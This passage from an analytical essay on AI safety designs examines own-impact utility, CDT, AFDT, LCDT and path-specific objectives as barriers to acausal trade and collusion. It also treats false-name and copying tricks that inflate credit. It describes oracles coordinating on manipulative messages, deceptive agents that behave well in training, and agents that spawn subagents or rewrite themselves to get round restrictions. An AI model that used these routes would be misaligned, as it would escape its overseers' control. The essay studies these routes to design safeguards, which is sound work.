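3. Hugo values each item at only $5, so both should go to Rosa. But if he claims that they are worth $10 each, he gets both for about $4 and gains $6.

Honesty under one name therefore fails in at least one situation. Yokoo and colleagues also found that the original mechanism is safe if a bidder adds less to the total value the more bidders there already are. Hugo's false names violate this condition. When only Rosa is bidding, the total is $100. Adding one false name with a bid of $80 leaves it unchanged, but adding the other then raises it by $60 (own arithmetic). An auction of identical items meets the condition if each further item is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Armstrong's barrier also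 failed when contributions were worth more together.

Difference rewards have the same weakness if a system rewards each identity separately. Suppose an idle factory will make 100 paperclips once someone enters a code. An AI that enters the whole code has a difference reward of 100. If it instead gives half the code to each of two subagents, the factory would stay idle if either one were missing, so each has a difference reward of 100 and the AI receives 200 in total (own arithmetic). Under Armstrong's p′ the total stays at 100, because both subagents result from the same event.

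### A copy for a larger share

Shapley values always add up to the total, so splitting the code doesn't increase the AI's credit: the two halves get 50 each. But Shapley values do reward copying. People who design markets for data discovered this because data is so easy to copy.

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) considers two sellers with identical data. Whoever joins first contributes everything and the other adds nothing, so each seller's Shapley value is 1/2 of the revenue. If one of them enters the same data again under another name, each of the three identical participants comes first a third of the time, so the seller with two names gets 2/3 and the honest seller's share falls to 1/3.

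More copies would increase the seller's share further. With nine copies in addition to the original, the seller would receive 10/11 of the revenue (own arithmetic). The copies don't benefit the market or the buyer.

*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment in which two parties supplied images of handwritten digits to train a model to tell 0, 2 and 8 apart. The first party had images of 0 and 8, and the second had images of 2 and 8. The second party then entered up to four copies of its data. When the researchers calculated Shapley values from the trained model's accuracy, the second party's combined share rose with each copy and the first party's fell. When they instead used a measure of value designed to resist copying, the two shares stayed equal.

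The table shows what each trick does to an AI's combined credit when the factory's 100 paperclips are at stake and every identity gets its own score (own arithmetic):

| Trick | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Splits the code between two subagents | rises from 100 to 200 | stays at 100 |
| Copies itself when a rival could do the same job | stays at 0 | rises from 50 to 67 |

Changing from one measure to the other therefore exchanges one opportunity for another.

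### What the remedies cost

Treating an agent and all its descendants as one participant would stop both tricks. For p′ this happens automatically, because everything Clippy creates follows from X. An auction or a credit scheme would need a record of who created whom, and agents have a reason to leave it incomplete. These families can also overlap. If Clippy and another AI each build half of a subagent that makes 100 paperclips, each has an impact of 100. The designer can merge the two families by giving both AIs a single switch-on event, but this removes the barrier between them.

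Organisers can instead check identities. Conitzer and Yokoo show that organisers needn't check everybody, as long as they ask for proof of identity from at least two names in every group that could be one person profiting from the split. Hugo can prove his identity for only one of his names, so the other has to drop out, and the one that remains loses to Rosa. This works because a person has one legal identity. Two copies of a program could each pass any test the original could, so a check on AIs would have to identify whoever runs them.

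Rules can also make a second name worthless. In the simplest auction that Conitzer and Yokoo review, the highest bidder gets all the items as a single bundle and pays the second-highest bid, so an extra name can only raise the price. But if Hugo would pay $70 for the first item, Ines $70 for the second and Rosa $80 for the pair, Rosa gets both, even though splitting them between Hugo and Ines would be worth $140 (own arithmetic).

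A better version gives the winner only the items they want and lets others bid for the rest. The price of a bundle is the highest competing bid that overlaps with it. In one of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, a bidder who wants two items pays $70 for them under one name and would pay $50 + $70 = $120 under two. But under certain conditions, no auction that is proof against false names does much better than the single bundle in the worst case.

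Voting is harder still. When voters can freely create false names and there are two options, the best possible rule is to choose an option if every vote is for it, and otherwise to toss a coin. If 100 voters want one option and one wants the other, each option has an even chance.

The rule can be less extreme if each extra name costs something. Suppose a tie gives each option a 50% chance of winning, and each vote of lead adds one percentage point. A false vote is then worth at most 1% of the value of winning, so nobody will cast one if an extra name costs more than that. But an option that leads by 25 votes still loses a quarter of the time. Copying a program may be so cheap that the rule would have to stay close to a coin toss.

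One remedy for credit measures is to change how they weigh different groups when averaging. The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every possible group of other participants, while the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of arrival. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that the Banzhaf value resists copying, as do other measures that give more weight to medium-sized and large groups. A large group probably contains the original already, so a copy adds little to it.

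Suppose again that either of two AIs could restart the factory. Under the Banzhaf value, each gets 50 because it is needed in one of two possible cases, when the other is absent. If one AI adds a copy, each of the three gets 25 because it is needed in only one of four cases, when both others are absent. The copier and its copy still get 50 in total. A second copy would lower the copier's total to 37.5 (own arithmetic).

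The first copy cuts the honest AI's credit from 50 to 25 paperclips and leaves 25 credited to nobody. An AI that wanted to beat its rival, and didn't care how much credit it had, would still make the copy. The same paper's "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the ordinary Shapley value to remove the gain from copying, guarantees only that the payments don't exceed the total. Both methods give up the guarantee that the shares add up to the total, which was the main argument for Shapley values.

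Teams of language models could face this choice if their members can start helpers. A trainer who credited members by their Shapley values would not have to worry about copying if she decided who was on the team. But if a model could start a helper during a task and training also rewarded it for the helper's share, it might learn to start helpers that repeat its own work. A trainer can prevent this by giving a model and its helpers one joint share, but she then needs another way to tell which of them did the useful work.

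## Changing how the agent reasons, or which effects count

Own-impact utility changes what Clippy wants but not how it reasons. A designer could instead keep the plain goal that many paperclips exist, and either change how Clippy reasons about other agents or have it ignore some effects of its actions.

### A CDT oracle with the wrong partner

The simplest such change is to build an agent that follows CDT. When utility is additive and partners can't see X, a CDT agent with plain utility makes the same choices as an FDT agent with p′, and it doesn't have to estimate a never-on world. The CDT agent also refuses deals that the FDT agent with p′ can accept when paperclips are worth more together, or when Stapley can see X but still has to predict what Clippy will do.

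In 2019 Armstrong argued that causal decision theory (CDT) isn't enough to keep oracles from making deals. A designer can make her own oracle follow CDT, but someone else may be running another one with weaker security or a different design. If she controlled all the oracles, she could use simpler remedies, such as a single erasure for all of them.

Suppose her oracle follows CDT, the other follows FDT, and each knows the other's code. As in the earlier deal between two oracles, people who read a manipulative message build a powerful AI, which rewards the other oracle if it was manipulative too. An honest message earns 80% of the maximum reward if no such AI appears and nothing if one does. A manipulative message earns the full reward if the AI appears and nothing otherwise. Each oracle has a separate 1% chance of an erasure. The table shows what the CDT oracle can expect when an erasure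 hides its own answer (own arithmetic):

| The CDT oracle's message | The FDT oracle is honest | The FDT oracle is manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.008 |
| Manipulative | 0 | 0.99 |

If the FDT oracle is honest, the CDT oracle does best by being honest too. But the FDT oracle can commit to manipulation before the CDT oracle decides. The CDT oracle reads the FDT oracle's code, treats the manipulative message as a fact it can't change, and joins in. Each then expects 0.99 instead of 0.8. The FDT oracle doesn't need to commit early, because its theory lets it follow the policy it would have wanted to commit to. The CDT oracle only needs to be able to predict this.

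A commitment like this wouldn't work on a CDT Clippy in the original game, where defecting earns one more paperclip whatever Stapley does. It works on the oracle because the oracle's best message depends on the other oracle's message. Armstrong counts a group of only CDT oracles as safe, but the table suggests that their safety depends on what they expect of each other. If each expected the other to be manipulative, each would do best by being manipulative too.

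### Why a CDT agent might rewrite itself

Newcomb's Problem shows why CDT isn't stable, which was Armstrong's earlier objection. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that CDT agents tend to get less money, and a CDT agent that hears about the problem the day before the prediction can predict this. If it rewrites itself to take only the closed box, the rewrite will cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 there, so CDT recommends the rewrite.

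This argument holds only if the rewrite causes a different prediction, so an agent that the predictor studied yesterday gains nothing by rewriting itself today. Similarly, a CDT Clippy might turn itself into an agent that keeps its word to partners who will later inspect its code. By its own standards, it would gain nothing from becoming an agent that trades with other universes (own working). But Clippy might adopt a simpler rule, such as cooperating with anyone who predicts it accurately, which would also cover partners in other universes.

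### Planning around a default act

Armstrong's alternative combines the two theories. He called it anti-FDT, or AFDT. The designer gives the agent a default act, such as leaving the page blank, and the agent then decides in three steps:

1. It supposes that its decision procedure outputs the default act. It supposes the same of its copies, of any simulation of it and of any agent whose reasoning mirrors its own.
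2. It works out what all the other agents would do in that case.
3. It treats their responses as fixed and picks the act with the best effects.

In simplified notation, AFDT picks the act a with the highest

E[U | do(rule = a₀), do(act = a)]

where a₀ is the default act. An FDT agent would put a in both places, because it treats its act and the output of its rule as one choice. AFDT uses the rule to predict other agents and then chooses the act separately.

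In the oracle example, suppose the default is a blank page. If the AFDT oracle sent a blank page, nobody would build the AI, so the FDT oracle would gain nothing from a manipulative message. The AFDT oracle therefore expects the FDT oracle to be honest, and its best reply is an honest message. The FDT oracle can predict this, so it has no reason to manipulate.

AFDT also makes Clippy defect, whatever its default, because once Stapley's response is fixed, defecting always earns one more paperclip.

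Armstrong thought this a more principled way to block acausal trade than his 2015 barrier, and it works in cases where the barrier fails. When n paperclips were worth n², a Clippy with p′ accepted a partial deal in which it made 0.9 paperclips and got 5 from Stapley. An AFDT Clippy whose default is to defect expects nothing from Stapley, so it values the deal at 0.9² = 0.81 and refusing at 1, and it refuses (own arithmetic). It also still values other people's paperclips and doesn't want the never-on world to be empty, because its goal hasn't changed.

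The method suits counterfactual oracles because they care only about worlds where nobody reads their answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke also designed a low-bandwidth oracle, which does care about the world where people read its answer and is safe because it can transmit very little information. If several of these oracles answer in turn, each can add a piece to a dangerous plan, knowing that the next will see it and continue. Even CDT oracles would do this, because each message helps to cause the next. AFDT doesn't prevent it either. Armstrong considers CDT and AFDT safe, but FDT dangerous, if the oracles answer simultaneously and in isolation.

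### What AFDT gets wrong

Armstrong warned that AFDT is not a good decision theory. Suppose an AFDT agent faces Newcomb's Problem and its default is to take one box. It assumes that the predictor foresaw this and filled the closed box, so it takes both boxes and expects $1,001,000. But the predictor actually foresaw that it would take both and left the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. For the same reason, it defects against a copy of itself.

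An AFDT agent can be exploited because it plans around other agents' responses to an act it may not take. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The AFDT player wins if the sides differ, and the other player wins if they match. If the AFDT player's default is heads, it expects the other player to show heads to match it, so it shows tails. An opponent who can follow this reasoning also shows tails and wins every time.

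In other games, the result depends on the default. Suppose two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. An AFDT hunter whose default is to hunt hares expects its copy to do the same, so neither gets a stag. If the default is to hunt the stag, they hunt it together.

A partner can also exploit AFDT by pretending its choice is inevitable. If the other oracle would send a manipulative message even in response to a blank page, the AFDT oracle's best reply is manipulative too. To avoid this, the AFDT oracle has to notice that the other has nothing to gain by manipulating people on its own. An earlier AI might have built the other oracle so that it could send only manipulative messages. In that case, the AFDT oracle has to consider what the earlier AI would have built if it had expected a blank page.

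AFDT requires the agent to know which agent it is. If it can't tell which of several copies it is, even a CDT agent may consider which policy would be best for all of them, and this reopens the loophole that simulations provide. Armstrong also expects an AFDT agent to try to build a successor that doesn't use AFDT, so its developers would have to make sure that neither the agent nor further training removed AFDT.

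### Would an agent with own-impact utility replace itself?

An FDT agent with p′ judges a rewrite by the impact it would have. If partners can't see X, Clippy has no reason to give itself plain utility, because it places no value on the deals that would result.

Suppose a partner will inspect Clippy's code and pay ten paperclips if it finds an agent that keeps its promises. A CDT Clippy might rewrite itself to get this deal, but a Clippy with p′ doesn't need to. In the never-on world there is no running Clippy to inspect and the partner pays nothing, so the deal already has an impact of 10. The same is true of any deal that could tempt a CDT agent to rewrite itself, because the rewrite the partner responds to happens only if X does (own working).

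Own-impact utility is therefore more stable than CDT partly because an agent that has it already accepts the deals that make CDT unstable. This makes the agent easier to predict, but no more likely to refuse deals. A designer who could permanently prevent a CDT agent from rewriting itself would have a stronger barrier to cooperation.

This stability has exceptions. Clippy might give itself plain utility to deal with a partner that can see X and deals only with plain agents, just as it might build a plain subagent for such a partner. If it expected to meet only partners that can't see X, it might also simplify itself into a CDT agent with plain utility, which would make the same choices without having to estimate the never-on world. Clippy would not object to this change, even though it would remove the barrier from its goal.

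### A decision theory that is deliberately limited

*Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, discusses these deals because of a different concern, deception. A deceptive AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals afterwards. To prevent this, Xu and Hubinger want AIs to be myopic, which here means never giving up reward now to get more later.

In their example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 in the next. A myopic agent should press it. But suppose the agent believes its predecessor reasoned the same way. If it presses the button, its predecessor probably did too, and its score is 1 − 10 = −9. If it doesn't, its predecessor probably didn't either, and its score is 0. The agent therefore doesn't press the button, even though it cares about only one episode.

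With own-impact utility, the agent would press the button, provided each episode's agent had its own switch-on event. The predecessor's press takes away 10 points whether or not the present agent is on, so pressing has an impact of 1 and not pressing has an impact of 0 (own arithmetic).

Xu and Hubinger suggest looking for a "dumb decision theory" whose followers would do all of the following:

- Defect against their own copies and take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.
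- Cheat on acausal deals, by pretending to accept them and then not delivering.
- Never wonder which of several possible agents they are.
- Refuse "counterfactual muggings", in which an agent pays a cost because a version of itself in other circumstances would benefit.
- Never turn themselves into agents without these properties, and never build such agents.

In one illustration of counterfactual mugging, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give up 1 point so that its predecessor gets 10. The agent might give up the point because its predecessor might be simulating it to decide whether to let it exist. Without that possibility, the agent would seem to have no reason to give up the point, since it already exists.

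Xu and Hubinger say that a CDT agent meets every condition on this list except the one against rewriting itself, though they are less sure that it never questions which agent it is. They cite both of Armstrong's methods as possible ways to make an agent cheat on acausal deals.

An FDT agent with p′ that values the money it collects would take only one box in Newcomb's Problem. In the never-on world it collects nothing, whatever the predictor has put in the box, so taking one box has an impact of $1,000,000 and taking both has an impact of $1,000 (own arithmetic). Utility isn't additive here, because the money in the box is worth something only if the agent is there to take it. Stapley's paperclips, by contrast, count even if Clippy isn't there.

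One commenter felt "a sense of doom" at the thought of controlling ever more capable AIs by keeping them stupid in selected ways. Another replied that such an agent needn't be stupid by its own standards, since it could conclude that agents that trade are wasting utility. But he conceded that the agents that trade would do better on the problems agents actually face.

The first commenter also thought the rule about identity was too weak, because an agent can be sure who it is and also sure that it's in a simulation. Ruling this out would require the agent to believe that it is on an original planet and that no outside intelligence arranged for people to build it. He doubted that anyone could shape an AI's beliefs so precisely.

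### An agent that thinks it can't influence others

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) describes a stricter version of CDT, in which the L stands for "lonely". The agent starts with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points are decisions. Before choosing, it finds every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own future decisions, and deletes the last arrow in each path. It then replaces the decision at the end of each path with a fixed estimate of what the agent making that decision will do.

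Suppose Stapley will inspect Clippy's work at one o'clock and hand over ten paperclips if there are ten staples. A CDT Clippy would accept, because making the staples causes the payment. An LCDT Clippy expects the same number of paperclips from Stapley whatever it does, so it makes one more paperclip for itself and no staples (own arithmetic). LCDT therefore blocks ordinary trade as well as acausal trade.

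LCDT is meant to expose bad intentions during training. In one test problem, an agent doesn't know whether it is in training, where an overseer is watching, or in deployment, where nobody is watching. Defecting ends the run and earns 1 point in training or 4 in deployment. A CDT agent may cooperate in training to reach the larger reward later. An LCDT agent believes it can't influence the overseer, so it sees no advantage in waiting. It always defects, so the developers can see the problem and correct it.

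This change severely limits what the agent can do. An LCDT agent wouldn't ask someone to open a door, because it believes that asking can't affect what the person does. If its reward came directly from a person, every policy would look equally good to it. LCDT's supporters therefore want to use it mainly for imitation, such as predicting what a person would answer after consulting simulated copies of herself.

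Readers raised several objections:

- An agent considers burning someone's kite. It must go on expecting the person to fly the kite about as often as before, even though the kite is gone. One critic concluded that an agent that believes it can't influence anyone must believe that it can't influence anything. A defender accepted that such beliefs are incoherent but thought they did no harm in an agent that only imitates.
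- An agent that can't change which of two buttons you press can still swap the wires behind them. The reply was that it would have no reason to hide what it had done, so an overseer could notice.
- The agent has to know which parts of its diagram are agents. If it modelled a person as a network of brain cells, it could look for inputs that produce the behaviour it wants.
- It might delete itself to free disk space, because it believes that its future self's decisions can't depend on this. A defender answered that it would also do so in training, where developers could correct it.
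- Someone could run a thousand simulated copies of it and reward them with a simple program. The program isn't an agent, so LCDT doesn't cut the link to the reward.

The table compares the four designs in cases that came up earlier. It assumes that Stapley offers enough to make the deal worthwhile and that nobody has told the agent to rule out being in a simulation (own working):

| Stapley's offer | FDT with p′ | CDT | AFDT | LCDT |
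|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can't see X, and utility is additive | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Can't see X, and n paperclips are worth n² | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Sees X but has to predict Clippy's act | accepts | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Inspects the staples before paying | accepts | accepts | accepts | refuses |
| Simulates Clippy and pays automatically | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |

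By this count, p′ is the weakest barrier of the four. But it has the advantage of leaving Clippy with accurate beliefs, whereas AFDT and LCDT work by having the agent plan with false beliefs.

### Counting only some causal routes

A designer can also choose which effects of an act count towards the agent's goal. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose this for parts of the world they call "delicate", such as people's political beliefs. It is hard to write down what people should believe, and an agent could do harm by deliberately changing their beliefs. They want the agent to have no incentive to influence the delicate part.

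For Clippy, the delicate part would be Stapley's choice. A small causal diagram has two routes from Clippy's act to the total number of paperclips:

- Clippy's act → Clippy's paperclips → total
- Clippy's act → Stapley's choice → Stapley's paperclips → total

The objective counts only effects that travel along the first route. The designer picks a default act, estimates what Stapley would choose in response to it, and scores each of Clippy's acts as if Stapley had made that choice. If f(a) is what Clippy makes by doing a, and g(a₀) is what Stapley makes in response to the default, Clippy maximises

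u(f(a) + g(a₀))

With p′, Stapley's response depends on Clippy's policy and cancels out only when utility is additive. A path-specific objective fixes Stapley's response from the start, so that response can't give Clippy a reason to trade, even when utility isn't additive, such as when n paperclips are worth n² (own working).

An ordinary causal diagram has no arrow from Clippy's act to the choice of a Stapley in another universe, so a CDT agent already ignores that connection. For an FDT agent, the designer would have to add an arrow from Clippy's decision rule to Stapley's choice and then exclude it, which gives the same calculation as AFDT. LCDT is similar, but it treats every other agent's decision as delicate.

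Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as if he will stay where he is, so pushing him gains nothing and it goes the long way. If he falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. The objective removes the incentive to push him without adding one to keep him out of the river.

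They also ran a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Recommender systems earned a point for every click, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. At regular intervals, copies of the best systems replaced the worst. This selection favoured systems that made users' tastes more predictable. When the researchers instead scored the systems as if users' tastes had followed a default course, tastes drifted less and the recommendations stayed about as accurate.

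Tastes still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. Removing an incentive to cause an effect doesn't prevent the effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that an agent is unlikely to damage it by accident. They compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens easily for someone who knows where to press but survives being used as a mallet. They consider stability hard to prove. Designers also can't measure path-specific effects that take more than one step by experiment alone, and need a simulation or further assumptions.

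Building a subagent doesn't automatically let an agent get around a path-specific objective. Suppose Clippy builds a messenger to negotiate with Stapley. This adds a route from Clippy's act to the total, through the messenger and then Stapley's choice. The objective holds Stapley's choice fixed, so Clippy gets no credit for anything the messenger obtains. If building the messenger would use up even a fraction of a paperclip, Clippy won't build it.

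A subagent can escape this restriction by changing what a choice causes without changing the choice. Suppose Stapley would make ten staples by default. Clippy could send a subagent to alter Stapley's machine so that it makes paperclips when Stapley asks for staples. Stapley's choice stays the same. Clippy gets credit for ten paperclips because its effect runs through the machine, as in the swapped-wires problem (own working). To prevent this, the designer would have to treat the machine as delicate too, along with anything else that turns Stapley's choices into paperclips.

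Under LCDT, Clippy believes that it can't influence the decisions of any helper it regards as an agent, so it sees little point in building such a helper. A factory or a machine with fixed instructions isn't an agent in Clippy's diagram, so Clippy can build one and count what it makes. The designer again has to decide what counts as an agent.

### What training selects for

Nobody writes a decision theory into today's language models, so it matters which one training favours. Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, a common training method, runs the agent many times and makes acts more likely when they earn more reward than expected. In the discussion of *Open Problems with Myopia*, a commenter argued that this method teaches reward-seeking agents to defect.

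Suppose an agent plays against its own copy with Armstrong's payoffs, and each independently cooperates with probability c. Cooperating earns 10c on average, and defecting earns 11c + (1 − c), or 1 + 10c. Defecting always earns 1 more on average, so training makes it more likely. But the average reward is 1 + 9c, which falls from 5.5 to 1 as c falls from one half to 0 (own arithmetic). Training makes both copies worse off because it credits each act only with what followed it, and the copy's behaviour varies independently of that act.

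Other ways of training would select for cooperation. Suppose a developer compared whole agents after each had played its own copy. An agent that always cooperated would earn 10 and one that always defected would earn 1, so the developer would keep the cooperator. Training would also favor cooperation if both copies used the same random draws, because the copies would then always act alike (own arithmetic). The commenter made a similar exception for population-based training, which copies the agents that performed best, as in the recommender simulation.

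This is an argument about incentives, not an experiment. It applies only if training includes games similar enough to those the agent will face later. The commenter was less confident about the rest of the list. He thought training would do little to stop an agent from acting on the belief that it might be in a simulation, and that an agent that reasoned for long enough might still decide to rewrite itself.

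In 2024, Oesterheld and other colleagues also published a set of questions that ask language models about Newcomb-like problems directly. Some questions have an agreed answer and test whether a model understands the theories. Others ask for the model's own judgement on points where decision theorists disagree. More capable models tended to give answers closer to evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best evidence of a good outcome. An agent that followed this theory would cooperate with its copy. These answers suggest the opposite of the argument about training, though a model that favours a theory when asked may not follow it when it acts.
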